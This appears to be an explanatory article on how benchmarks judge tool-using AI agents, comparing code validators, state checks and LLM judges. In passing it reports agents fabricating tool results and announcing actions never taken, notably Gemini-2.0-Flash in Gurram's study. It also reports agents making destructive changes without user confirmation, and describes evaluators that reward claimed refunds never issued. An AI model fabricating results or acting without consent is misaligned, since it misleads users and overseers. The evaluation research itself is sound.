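# Checking whether tool-using AI agents succeed: programmatic validators and LLM judges

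## What an automatic evaluator does

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool can be any function that a program can call, such as a web search, a booking system or a file editor. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and after each task someone or something must decide whether the agent did what the task required. Human experts do this well but slowly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the complete records of 496 runs, which took 89 hours, or nearly eleven minutes a run. At that rate, evaluating ten models on the same tasks would take almost 900 hours.

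An evaluator turns a finished run into a pass-or-fail verdict or a score. There are two kinds of automatic evaluator. A programmatic validator is code that compares the agent's answer, its tool calls or the state it left behind with ground truth, meaning the answer or state that counts as correct. An LLM judge is a large language model that reads evidence about the run and gives the verdict. Both kinds make mistakes often enough to matter to anyone reading benchmark scores.

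### One run from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark simulates an airline, and a customer asks the agent to cancel booking R-5170 and report the refund. Before the run, the benchmark loads a database with known contents, called the starting state. In it, the booking is active, the customer has paid $412, and the fare carries a $50 cancellation fee, so the correct refund is $362. The agent cannot read this database directly. It has the customer's request, a page of airline policy and a list of tools.

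The agent calls a lookup tool with the booking number and gets the price and fare type. It finds the fee in the policy, tells the customer what the cancellation will cost and asks them to confirm. When the customer confirms, the agent calls the cancellation tool. The booking system changes the status of R-5170 from active to cancelled and records a $362 refund in a second table. The agent then tells the customer that the booking is cancelled and that $362 will go back to their card.

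The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and the final state is the database as the agent left it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines them separately because an agent may announce a booking when the database holds no reservation. In the example, an agent that never called the cancellation tool could send the same closing message.

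A simple evaluator for this task runs two checks. The first is a state check, code that inspects what the agent changed. It tests whether R-5170 is cancelled, the refund is $362 and all other bookings are unchanged. The second check looks for "362" in the reply. The run passes only if both checks succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, scores runs this way, multiplying a 0 or 1 for the database by a 0 or 1 for the reply.

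An evaluator is a function E that takes a trajectory t and a final state s and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Benchmarks differ in how much of t and s the function uses. In *WebArena*, a benchmark of web tasks, the function can also inspect intermediate states. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) summarizes success on such tasks as either matching the answer or validating the final state, depending on the task.

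Let H(t, s) be the verdict of a careful expert who sees everything: the request, the policy, every call, and the database before and after. A perfect evaluator has E(t, s) = H(t, s) on every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues define agreement in essentially this way. Suppose the agent had cancelled the booking before the customer said yes, which breaks the airline's policy. The database and the reply would look the same, so both checks would pass, but an expert who read the conversation would fail the run.

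The "sees everything" condition is demanding, and studies do not always meet it. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 trajectories without knowing the LLM judge's verdicts, and each expert received exactly the information that the judge had. This design isolates how well the judge assesses the evidence it has, but it cannot reveal a gap in that evidence, because the experts would miss the same thing. The aim also assumes that H exists, meaning that experts would agree with each other. Anthropic treats such agreement as a test of the task itself, in which two specialists working separately should reach the same verdict.

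### The Model Context Protocol

Many recent benchmarks connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives all tools the same interface. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, since December 2025 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). An application such as a chat assistant acts as the host and runs one client for each server. Each server offers tools, data or ready-made prompts. To use a tool, the client sends a short structured message with the tool's name and its arguments, for instance the cancellation tool and "R-5170". In the July 2026 version, each message carries all the protocol information the server needs. At that release, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software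 kits. Because all calls have the same format, evaluators can easily log and compare them. The whole conversation stays with the host, according to the Model Context Protocol architecture documents, so a benchmark has to record the trajectory there and fetch the final state separately from the system behind the server.

### Right and wrong verdicts

An evaluator can err by marking a failed run as a success (a false pass) or a successful run as a failure (a false fail). The table compares an evaluator's verdicts on 100 invented runs with an expert's.

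| | Expert: success | Expert: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: pass | 36 | 9 (false passes) | 45 |
| Evaluator: fail | 4 (false fails) | 51 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Precision is the share of passes that were true successes (36 of 45, or 80%). Recall is the share of true successes that the evaluator passed (36 of 40, or 90%). Specificity is the share of true failures that it rejected (51 of 60, or 85%). Agreement is the share of all runs on which the evaluator and the expert gave the same verdict (87 of 100, or 87%). The benchmark would report a success rate of 45% for an agent whose true rate is 40%. The evaluator got 13 verdicts wrong, but the gap is only five points because its four wrong rejections offset four of its nine wrong passes.

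Agreement has a weakness of its own. If only 5 of 100 runs truly succeed, an evaluator that fails everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time and has learned nothing about any run. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the evaluator in the table assigned its 45 passes and 55 fails at random, it would agree with the expert on 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.51 of the runs. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.73. The evaluator that fails every run has a kappa of zero.

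Published values vary widely. *PaperArena* (2025) reports 98.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.97 for an LLM judge of answers to questions about scientific papers, measured on one model's responses. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 for judging success in multi-turn dialogues with tools, and calls it "substantial agreement". The customary labels for kappa sound too reassuring. With pass rates like those in the table, a kappa of 0.68 means that judge and human disagree on about 16 runs in 100.

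Both kinds of error occur in real benchmarks. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a false fail in τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, that closely resembles the airline example. A user wanted two reservations cancelled and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two that remained cost $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. The database and all five expected tool calls were correct, but the evaluator searched the reply for "1628", a total that wrongly included flights the user was cancelling. In a false pass from the same benchmark, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without processing either return. The run passed because the unchanged database matched the evaluator's expected result. Across the four benchmark families in the audit, 92 of the 496 official verdicts (18.5%) contradicted the experts, with errors from both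 validators and judges.

### The case for code and the case for a judge

A programmatic validator returns the same verdict every time it checks the same record and final state. It costs almost nothing to run, and when it is wrong, a developer can find the faulty line. It can also read state that never appears in the conversation, so an agent that reports a refund fails if the refunds table is empty. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and objectivity among the strengths of code-based checks, and brittleness as their main weakness, because they fail valid results that come in an unexpected form.

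Somebody also has to write the evaluator's code. For *MCP-Universe*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) built 84 distinct evaluators for 231 tasks on live MCP servers, accepting "much heavier human labor" to avoid using an LLM judge. Their reasons were that a judge's knowledge is static while some of their tasks depend on real-time data, and that judges hallucinate and favour certain styles of writing.

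An LLM judge can use one prompt for many tasks, with no custom code for each, and can give credit for a solution nobody foresaw. Suppose the agent in the airline example finds that the policy lets the customer switch to a refundable fare for free before cancelling, and so get back all $412. A validator that expects $362 fails the run, but a judge that reads the policy may well pass it. Anthropic reports a similar case, in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a τ²-bench flight-booking task and "failed" the task as written, with a result that served the user better. However, a judge can return different verdicts on the same run, costs more than code, and needs calibration against human graders before anyone can rely on it.

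The difference between validators and judges is less clear in practice. A judge can use hidden state if the benchmark provides it, and *MM-ToolSandBox* gives its judge the database changes from each run. A validator can also accept several correct outcomes if its developer anticipated them. A clearer difference is that a validator reaches its verdict by applying a rule fixed in advance, while a judge interprets the evidence anew each time.

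### A short history, 2021 to 2025

Before agents, evaluators of generated text mostly measured how closely it resembled a reference text. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short word sequences the two share. This works badly for computer programs, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran the programs instead. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. They also found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, so a higher BLEU score did not necessarily mean more working code.

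Unit tests can't check open-ended chat, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used strong language models to compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The models also showed biases, including a tendency to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first. These results are about which of two replies people prefer, not whether an agent completed a task such as cancelling a booking.

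A month later, in July 2023, two agent benchmarks took different approaches to the same problem. A task usually has many valid sequences of actions, so comparing an agent's steps with one reference sequence would fail good runs. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected 16,464 real web services from a public marketplace. The services changed over time, and the team judged it infeasible to fix one correct path for each instruction. They had ChatGPT decide whether each run had succeeded, and its pass verdicts matched those of human annotators 87.1% of the time. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) hosted its own copies of a shop, a forum, a code repository and a content management system, which could be reset to a known state. This allowed the team to write validators that inspect the resulting databases and pages for most of the 812 tasks that change something or end on a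 particular page. They still used GPT-4 to compare answers whose wording could vary.

Control over the environment probably explains much of the split, and later benchmarks fit the pattern. τ-bench compares simulated databases with a goal state. AppWorld, a set of 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, also tests for changes the task did not call for, according to the benchmark comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). When MCP made live services easy to connect, designers divided again, relying on code in MCP-Universe and an LLM judge in LiveMCPBench.

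### Why the choice matters

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that task completion is still the predominant measure of an agent. Developers use it to rank models and decide which ones to deploy. The ranking depends on what the evaluator measures. In *ToolTurns*, scores for dialogue quality and task completion ranked the models quite differently, with a correlation of only 0.23. A team that chose an agent for its dialogue quality could easily end up with one that completes fewer tasks.

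Verdicts are also used to train models. Qin and colleagues kept only the 126,486 solution paths that had passed and trained their own model on them. In reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, an evaluator can supply the reward directly. Zhou and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both call their success functions rewards, and *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while talking with a user. Errors do more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because false fails steer a model away from solutions that worked and false passes reinforce the behavior that produced them. If an evaluator checks only the final message, an agent in training can earn full reward for announcing refunds it never issued.

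## Checking tool calls and the state the agent leaves behind

Code can check an agent's work by looking at the tool calls it made or at the state those calls left behind. Calls are easier to obtain because the program that runs the agent already logs them in a structured form. But checking calls can reject good work if the agent made different calls from the ones expected. Checking state avoids much of this problem, but code must be able to read the state, and someone must decide which parts of it matter.

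### Matching a call with a reference

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known benchmark that scores individual calls. BFCL compares calls as abstract syntax trees, a method that scales to thousands of functions. A syntax tree is the structure a parser builds from program text. For a call, it has the function's name at the root and a branch for each argument. Comparing trees instead of raw text ignores differences that don't change the call, such as spacing.

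Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, which ports part of the leaderboard to another evaluation framework, gives a typical item. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model can call `calc_binomial_probability`, which takes a number of trials n, a number of successes k and a probability p. The reference call has n=20, k=5 and p=0.6.

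A matcher first parses the model's output, and a call that does not parse fails. It then checks that the function name matches and that all required arguments are present with the right data types, which are the checks *APIGen* (2024) lists for BFCL. Finally, it compares the argument values. If a model swaps n and k, the call is still well formed and both arguments are still integers, so only the value comparison catches the mistake.

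Even this item has more than one right answer. The chance of five sixes in 20 rolls equals the chance of 15 non-sixes, so a call with n=20, k=15 and p=0.4 gives the same probability. A matcher that compares arguments rejects this call. In some BFCL categories, including this item's, the evaluator runs the call and compares the result. That would accept the alternative if the comparison tolerates rounding.

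*Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses. Call matching works well when the call itself is the answer, but much less well for long tasks, because an agent may need to look things up, recover from errors or choose among several routes.

### Comparing one simulated state with another

BFCL's multi-turn tasks therefore use a different check. They run on eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency, with 128 functions between them. Each conversation has several user turns, and each turn has its own reference calls. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checker's code and describe what it does after each turn:

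1. It runs the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another.
2. It compares the public attributes of the two copies, skipping any whose name starts with an underscore, and requires them to be equal.
3. It requires every result that the reference calls returned in that turn to appear somewhere among the results the agent has received so far.

The code also contains a test of the order of calls, but the developers have disabled it, so the agent can choose how to reach the reference state. The third step still limits that choice somewhat, because an agent that finds the same fact with a different function may never receive the result that the checker tests for.

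Extra calls don't lower an agent's score if the final state is correct, so an agent that deletes a file and recreates it scores the same as one that left the file alone. The checker also doesn't check private attributes, such as the file system's current folder, so an agent can move to the wrong folder and still pass until a later call exposes the mistake. The user's turns follow a script, so an agent that asks a question gets no answer. An agent that asks before deleting something fails because it makes no call in that turn.

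In the benchmark's base category, 322 of the 734 reference turns contain at least one destructive call, meaning one that reaches a third party or can't be undone, and none includes a confirmation first. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed logged runs and also failed any conversation with a duplicate write or a destructive call that was not in the reference. The ranking of 11 open models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But Llama-xLAM-2-8B, the leader, fell from 77.0% to 62.5% in the base category, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and overtook it.

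They use a broad definition of "destructive" that includes any function at least one of four annotators marked as such, for example overwriting a file. The leader's drop changes little under narrower definitions, staying between 14.0 and 14.5 points for every one they tried.

### Hashing the final database

τ-bench looks at the database once, at the end of the conversation. For each task, annotators record the write calls that a correct run makes, and applying those calls to the starting database gives the one accepted outcome. Its successor keeps the same check, which Vaghasiya and colleagues describe as a comparison of database hashes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string. Two identical databases, written out in the same order, give the same string, and a change of one character almost certainly gives a different one. The evaluator can then compare two strings instead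 of thousands of records. The drawback is that unequal hashes give no hint of where the databases differ, so a developer who wants to know must keep both copies.

The agent can look up any information and word its messages in any way, since neither affects the database. But every task must have exactly one correct outcome. A language model plays the customer in τ-bench, and if its instructions leave out the refund method, it may choose the credit card in one run and a gift card in the next. Either would be acceptable in a real shop, but only one matches the reference. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task with a low or zero success rate.

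To pass a task in the retail and airline domains of τ²-bench, an agent must leave the database in the correct state and tell the user the required information, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

These checks require a simulated company with working tools. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, call such back ends costly to build and change, and propose a simulation that is driven by a language model but still scores the final state. The tools themselves also need testing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audits whether tools in τ²-bench and three other benchmarks actually change state when they are supposed to. A hash comparison can miss a tool that reports a refund without recording it, because the agent's calls and the reference calls both leave the database unchanged and the hashes match.

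### Testing separate conditions

A state predicate is a small function that checks one aspect of the state, such as whether a booking is cancelled, and returns true or false. An evaluator can use several predicates and pass the agent's run if all of them return true. This method ignores any field that no predicate checks.

The telecom domain of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses only such tests. Each problem in it has three kinds of function. An initialization function creates the fault, for example by turning on airplane mode on a simulated phone. A solution function fixes it by turning airplane mode off. An assertion function tests the result, for example by checking whether the phone's service status is "connected". Combining these problems gives 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114.

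This construction lets the developers test the evaluator before any agent runs. Their generator applies all the solution functions and confirms that every assertion holds. It also confirms that the task stays unsolved until the last solution function has run. This second check seems especially useful because it catches assertions that are already true at the start or become true when the agent is only partway through.

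Predicates have the opposite weakness to hashes. They miss any damage their author did not think of. AppWorld's tests for unintended changes address this. One way to write such a test is to list all the differences between the database before and after the run, remove those the task allows, and fail the run if any are left.

### One return, seven runs

An invented shop task, modelled on the retail tasks in τ-bench, shows how these methods differ. A customer has received a water bottle and a desk lamp in one order. They want to return the bottle, get the money back on their card and keep the lamp. Shop policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. The reference is a single call:

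`return_items(order="W204", items=["bottle"], refund_to="card", note="changed mind")`

The call matcher in this example requires the agent's list of calls to equal the reference list, with identical arguments. The database check compares hashes. The short set of predicates checks that the bottle's status is "return requested" and that the refund goes to the card. The full set also checks that the lamp's status is still "delivered" and that nothing else in the database has changed, apart from the free-text note.

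| Run | Correct verdict | Call matching | Database hash | Short predicates | Full predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only the reference call, after confirmation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the order and the customer first | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Writes the note as "Changed mind." | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Returns both the bottle and the lamp | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
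| Returns the bottle, then changes the customer's address unasked | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Makes the right call, but the tool times out and records nothing | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Makes the right call without asking for confirmation | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** |

(Wrong verdicts are in bold.)

The full predicates do best, but someone had to decide that the address matters and the note doesn't. Using the hash required no such decision, but it rejected a run because of a capital letter and a full stop.

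No method in the table catches the missing confirmation in the last run, just as none would catch the unconfirmed cancellation in the airline example. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own benchmark, where full reward may be necessary for success but is not sufficient. Catching the missing confirmation requires checking the conversation, or at least whether the customer agreed before the write.

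Action matching, one of the criteria available in τ²-bench, is a looser check that requires only that each solution call appear somewhere in the trajectory. It would pass the agent that looked up the order first, but it would also pass the agent that changed the address, so it works better alongside a state check than in place of one.

### Milestones along the way

A check on the final state doesn't distinguish an agent that failed at the last step from one that never started. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) also scores progress. It has 1,032 scenarios for an assistant with 34 tools, and each scenario has milestones, which are events that must happen during the run.

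In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

- the settings database shows that cellular service is on;
- the agent searches the contacts with the right arguments;
- the agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments;
- the message database contains a message with exactly the right number and roughly the right text.

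The first two can happen in either order, but both must come before the third, and the third before the fourth. The agent can take any other steps in between, including trying to send the message, getting an error and working out why.

To score a run, the evaluator measures how closely each turn of the conversation matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then considers every way of assigning milestones to turns that respects the required order, and keeps the best average:

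score = max over allowed assignments of (1/m) × Σ similarity(milestone i, its assigned turn)

where m is the number of milestones. ToolSandbox also has minefields, which are events that must not happen. If the run matches a minefield at all, its score becomes zero. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. Any call to the tool that calculates time differences must then contain an invented time, so that call is a minefield.

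The result is a fraction, so calculating a pass rate requires a cutoff. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a score above 0.55 as success. This cutoff is generous because a run that fully matches three of four milestones and misses the fourth entirely scores 0.75 and counts as a success. The fractions are more useful for seeing how far agents get than for deciding whether they finished.

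According to the τ-bench paper, the benchmark compares the final database and the content of the replies, which leaves the sequence of actions fairly open. Lu and colleagues nevertheless criticize it for requiring one predetermined sequence. Milestones can be stricter in this respect, since an agent that got the phone number without searching the contacts would lose credit for skipping a step it did not need. Milestones also take a lot of work to write. One expert created each scenario while a second played the agent to test it, and Lu and colleagues report that this took deep knowledge of the tools and many iterations.

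### Where exact comparison goes wrong

In an audit comparing official verdicts with those of experts, Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn tasks from BFCL v4. The official checker passed 25 and failed 25. It reported "state mismatch" for 20 of the failures, and in the other five the model had made no call in a turn that required one.

The 20 mismatches included both real agent failures and evaluator faults. Some agents had left out a required action. In other cases, the states differed only in punctuation or in ways irrelevant to the task. The checker sometimes compared a whole object when only a few of its fields mattered, or stopped the run before the agent took a later action that would have corrected the state. The label "state mismatch" alone does not distinguish these cases.

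Most of these faults are fairly easy to fix. A developer can strip case and punctuation from free text before comparing it, though not from fields such as file names or passwords, where a full stop may matter. Comparing only the relevant fields instead of whole objects removes the incidental differences but misses damage elsewhere. If the task only asks for a final result, the checker can wait until the agent has finished. A checker that accepts only one sequence of calls is harder to fix, because somebody must either describe the goal without specifying the calls or think of the other valid sequences in advance.

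Most of the grading errors were on the strict side, at least in the part of the audit where false fails and false passes are easy to compare. Of 112 τ²-bench retail runs, eight were false fails and three were false passes.

Some failures arise earlier, when the evaluator turns the model's output into calls. BFCL uses a separate decoder for each model and silently drops any step it cannot decode. In the runs that Kovalenko and Redchych rescored, Phi-4-mini scored zero in all four multi-turn categories because the decoder found no calls in its output. Such a score may be poor evidence of whether the model can choose the right tool. A benchmark should at least report how many steps it dropped.

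### Reading the state of real applications

State is easy to check in simulated services because their developers decide how to store it. It is harder to check in ordinary desktop software, which was not built for this purpose and never shows much of the relevant state on screen. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built validators for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs and creative tools, and used them to score 1,000 tasks.

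Each application has its own Python module, which runs beside the application in a sandbox. The module offers a set of commands, called endpoints, that each read one part of the application's state and return it as structured data. There are 17.7 endpoints per application on average, and they get their information in several ways:

- For browsers, they can use the remote debugging protocol that web developers use to inspect pages.
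- For LibreOffice, they can use UNO, a programming interface that gives access to open documents.
- Many programs keep settings and history in SQLite databases, which the endpoints can query directly.
- Where none of this works, the endpoints can parse saved files or read the accessibility information that programs provide for screen readers.

A task combines several endpoints and has 6.9 checks on average. In one spreadsheet task, the agent must add sales commissions that depend on how much each person sold. The checks test that the headers are bold, that a certain cell contains an IF formula and that this formula gives the expected rate. They also cover rows with low, medium and high sales. Checking both the formula and its value makes sense, because an agent could type the right number without writing a formula, or write a formula that gives the wrong number.

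Some checks also catch unwanted changes. A music task asks for staccato marks on four cello notes "and nowhere else", and one check tests that the whole score has exactly four staccato marks. Other checks are looser. The same task specifies the pitches for two instruments, but one check only requires the score to have at least 52 notes. That check alone would accept 52 wrong notes, so other checks would have to test the pitches.

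OpenComputer gives partial credit equal to the share of checks that pass, and counts a task as a success only if all of them do. GPT-5.4 earned 88.4% of the available credit but completed 68.3% of the tasks. In applications where saving matters, the evaluator tries to save the agent's work before scoring it, because the checks might otherwise miss unsaved changes.

Validators that depend on an application's internals can break when those internals change. In one task, an agent imported three photos into the photo program darktable, tagged them and gave them star ratings. It did all of this correctly, but the validator marked four of the ten checks as failed. The validator had looked for tag names in the wrong database file, and its code counted the resulting missing-table error as a "no". The team found the mistake when a language model reached a different verdict on the same run, and corrected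 the query. A validator should distinguish a false condition from a check that could not run, and should never count the second against the agent.

Code cannot reliably check every condition. In a diagram, for example, it can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with at least one condition that their code could not reliably check, and left them out of the benchmark. This keeps the scores dependable but limits the benchmark to work that code can verify.

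### Tracing reported values back to tool outputs

State checks cover tasks that change something. When a user only asks a question, the state stays the same, so only the answer is left to check. The agent may have got that answer from a tool or made it up. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) built a validator that tells these cases apart and applied it to 33,583 runs by 13 agents with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools.

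The tools in this study are mostly deterministic, so the same arguments always return the same result. This lets the validator work out what a correct run should have seen. A run passes if it meets four conditions:

1. The agent executed every required call, in the right order where order matters.
2. The arguments of those calls, as executed, match what the user asked for.
3. For tasks that change something, the changes are exactly the required ones.
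4. The answer contains every required value, and every value in it comes from the correct tool output, from the user's question or from a simple calculation such as an average.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in London and the agent looks up Manchester. The call is valid, and the agent may report its result accurately, but the run fails the second condition. It probably also fails the fourth, because the temperature comes from the wrong output.

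The benchmark's original evaluators compared answers with stored references, and those references were poor. A typical one was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describes the task and contains no temperature. One evaluator was a text-matching rule that accepted an answer if it shared certain words with the reference. Another took the majority verdict of three LLM judges, which saw the same references. Gurram scored the same runs with all three evaluators:

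| | New validator | Three LLM judges | Text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6% | 29.4% | 63.4% |
| Effect of one wrong argument on the error rate, in percentage points | +22.0 | +2.5 | −3.2 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 94% of these runs. It often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same message, and the program running the agent accepted the answer without executing the call. The validator classified 51% of its runs as fabricated, meaning that the agent reported results or actions that no tool had produced. Text matching accepted many of these answers because they mentioned the right city or event. Across seven models, the rankings from the validator and from text matching were barely correlated (Kendall's τ, a measure of rank correlation, was 0.14).

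The second row comes from an experiment on 1,085 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, Gurram replaced an argument in the agent's first call with a valid but wrong one, such as a different city. This raised the error rate measured by the validator from 52.4% to 74.5%. The judges detected only a small, statistically insignificant effect because they already marked about two thirds of the unaltered runs as wrong. With text matching, the wrong argument appeared to help slightly, since an answer about the wrong city can still share words with the reference.

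The evidence supports trusting the validator over the other two here. It reproduced all 10,396 logged tool outputs that Gurram replayed. On 85 runs that people had also labelled, it disagreed with their majority verdict 18 times. A check against the correct tool outputs supported the validator in 16 of these cases and the people in none, and two were unclear. The people had seen the same uninformative references as the judges. Those references also limit what the study shows about LLM judges, since a judge that receives the tool outputs might do much better.

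The validator also needed correct references, and the benchmark's own were often wrong. In 360 of the 945 tasks that code could check (38%), the stored sequence of calls contradicted the user's question, for example by naming a different product. Gurram therefore derived the requirements from the questions. Using the stored sequences would have lowered the average success rate from 46.8% to 27.5%, even with the validator's code working as intended. No other choice in the validator's design changed the rate nearly as much.

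The exact rates of fabrication probably don't carry over to other settings. The agents saw the tools' names but not their required arguments, and the rule that accepted an answer alongside an unexecuted call encouraged made-up results. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this setup and in 93.5% when it used its built-in function-calling format. Gurram also developed the validator while looking at some of the same data. In the revised study, Gurram withdraws several claims from earlier versions that relied on the old evaluators, including the claim that a simple runtime monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools. Under the new validator, the runs on which the monitor made GPT-4o-mini abstain were no more likely to be wrong than runs picked at random.

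## Checking answers that do not change

Some questions have the same answer as long as the underlying data doesn't change. In WebArena's copy of an online shop, the customer with the most cancellations is always Samantha Jones. The developers can look up the name once, store it as the reference and have code compare every agent's answer with it. This static check depends on the comparison rule and the stored reference, and both are often wrong.

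### Writing a format check

Code has to find a value in the agent's answer before it can compare it. A format check makes the value easier to find by requiring a fixed structure. WebArena-Verified, a revised release of WebArena maintained by the software company ServiceNow, requires a short JSON object, which is text that stores data in named fields. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes four fields: the type of task (retrieving data, navigating or changing something), a status such as "SUCCESS", the retrieved data, and details of any error.

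One task asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. A format check for this task can test that:

- the answer parses as JSON;
- all the required fields are present;
- the status is one of the allowed codes;
- the data is a list of entries, each with a month and a numeric count.

An agent that reports 99 orders for January instead of 12 passes all four tests. Only the static check can catch the mistake, because it is the only check that uses the reference.

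The agent also has to know which format the evaluator expects. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* recommends stating it in the task, for example by asking for a list of objects with a "month" field and a "count" field. The original WebArena left the format open in some tasks. ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a guide to the new data format, describes a task that asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. Agents wrote addresses in different ways, and one included the town and the county. The new version asks for a name, a state and a zip code. The agent that included the town and the county also named only one airport, while the structured answer in the guide has two.

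### Five ways to compare one answer

Suppose a user asks what order 1042 cost, and the stored reference is "$1,250". A comparator is the piece of code that decides whether an answer matches the reference. This invented example uses five:

- Exact match requires identical text.
- Substring match requires the reference text to appear somewhere in the answer.
- Stripped match ignores case, removes everything except letters and digits, and then requires identical text.
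- Amount match reads the whole answer as a sum of money and compares the value and the currency.
- Amount within 1% does the same but accepts a small difference.

| Agent's answer | Correct verdict | Exact | Substring | Stripped | Amount | Amount within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,250 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1250.00 USD | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
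| The order cost $1,250. | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| $12.50 | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| $1,250.75 | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |
| It was not $1,250. | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Your orders cost $980, $1,250 and $2,100. | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(Wrong verdicts are in bold.)

Substring matching passes the last answer even though the agent listed every order and never said which one was 1042. Stripped matching passes $12.50 because removing the punctuation turns both amounts into "1250". The amount comparator makes one mistake, rejecting a correct answer because it is written as a sentence. A developer can prevent this by giving the amount its own field.

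### Normalisation, tolerance and lists

Normalisation means converting both values to a standard form before comparing them. It works best when the code knows the value's type. ServiceNow's *Evaluation Data Types* lists separate rules for money, dates, durations, distances, coordinates, street addresses, web addresses and several simpler types. The duration rule parses "1h 30m" as a length of time, the distance rule converts between units, and the date rule converts several formats to one. In the monthly orders task, an agent wrote "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the evaluator converted all three to full lowercase names before comparing them.

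Each conversion can also remove a difference that matters. If the code drops currency symbols, €1,250 matches $1,250. A rule cannot determine whether "03/04/2023" is in March or April unless the task specifies the order of day and month. ServiceNow's result files store the raw answer next to the normalised one, which lets a developer see what the conversion did.

Numbers may need a tolerance. An answer a passes against a reference r if

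|a − r| ≤ max(t, p × |r|)

where t is a fixed margin and p is a proportion. Suppose a distance should be 12.4 km and the agent rounds it to 12. A fixed margin of 0.5 km accepts this answer. Counts and prices usually need no tolerance beyond rounding. A proportion is risky for them because the margin grows with the reference: at 1%, an answer about a $1,250 order can be $12.50 off.

For lists, the developer must decide whether order matters, as it does for a ranking but not for a list of airports. ServiceNow's *AgentResponseEvaluator* has a setting for this. Either way, the code should check that the answer has every reference item and no extra ones. Substring tests check only for missing items, so an answer that lists every candidate passes. Comparing the lists as mathematical sets ignores repetition. If three reviews have ratings of 4, 4 and 5, an answer of "4, 5" would pass.

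Checking against a single reference answer can be unfair when results tie. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BIRD, a benchmark in which models write database queries. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, one reasonable query returns all of them and another returns only one. The evaluator should accept both, or the question should specify how to handle ties.

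### WebArena's false passes

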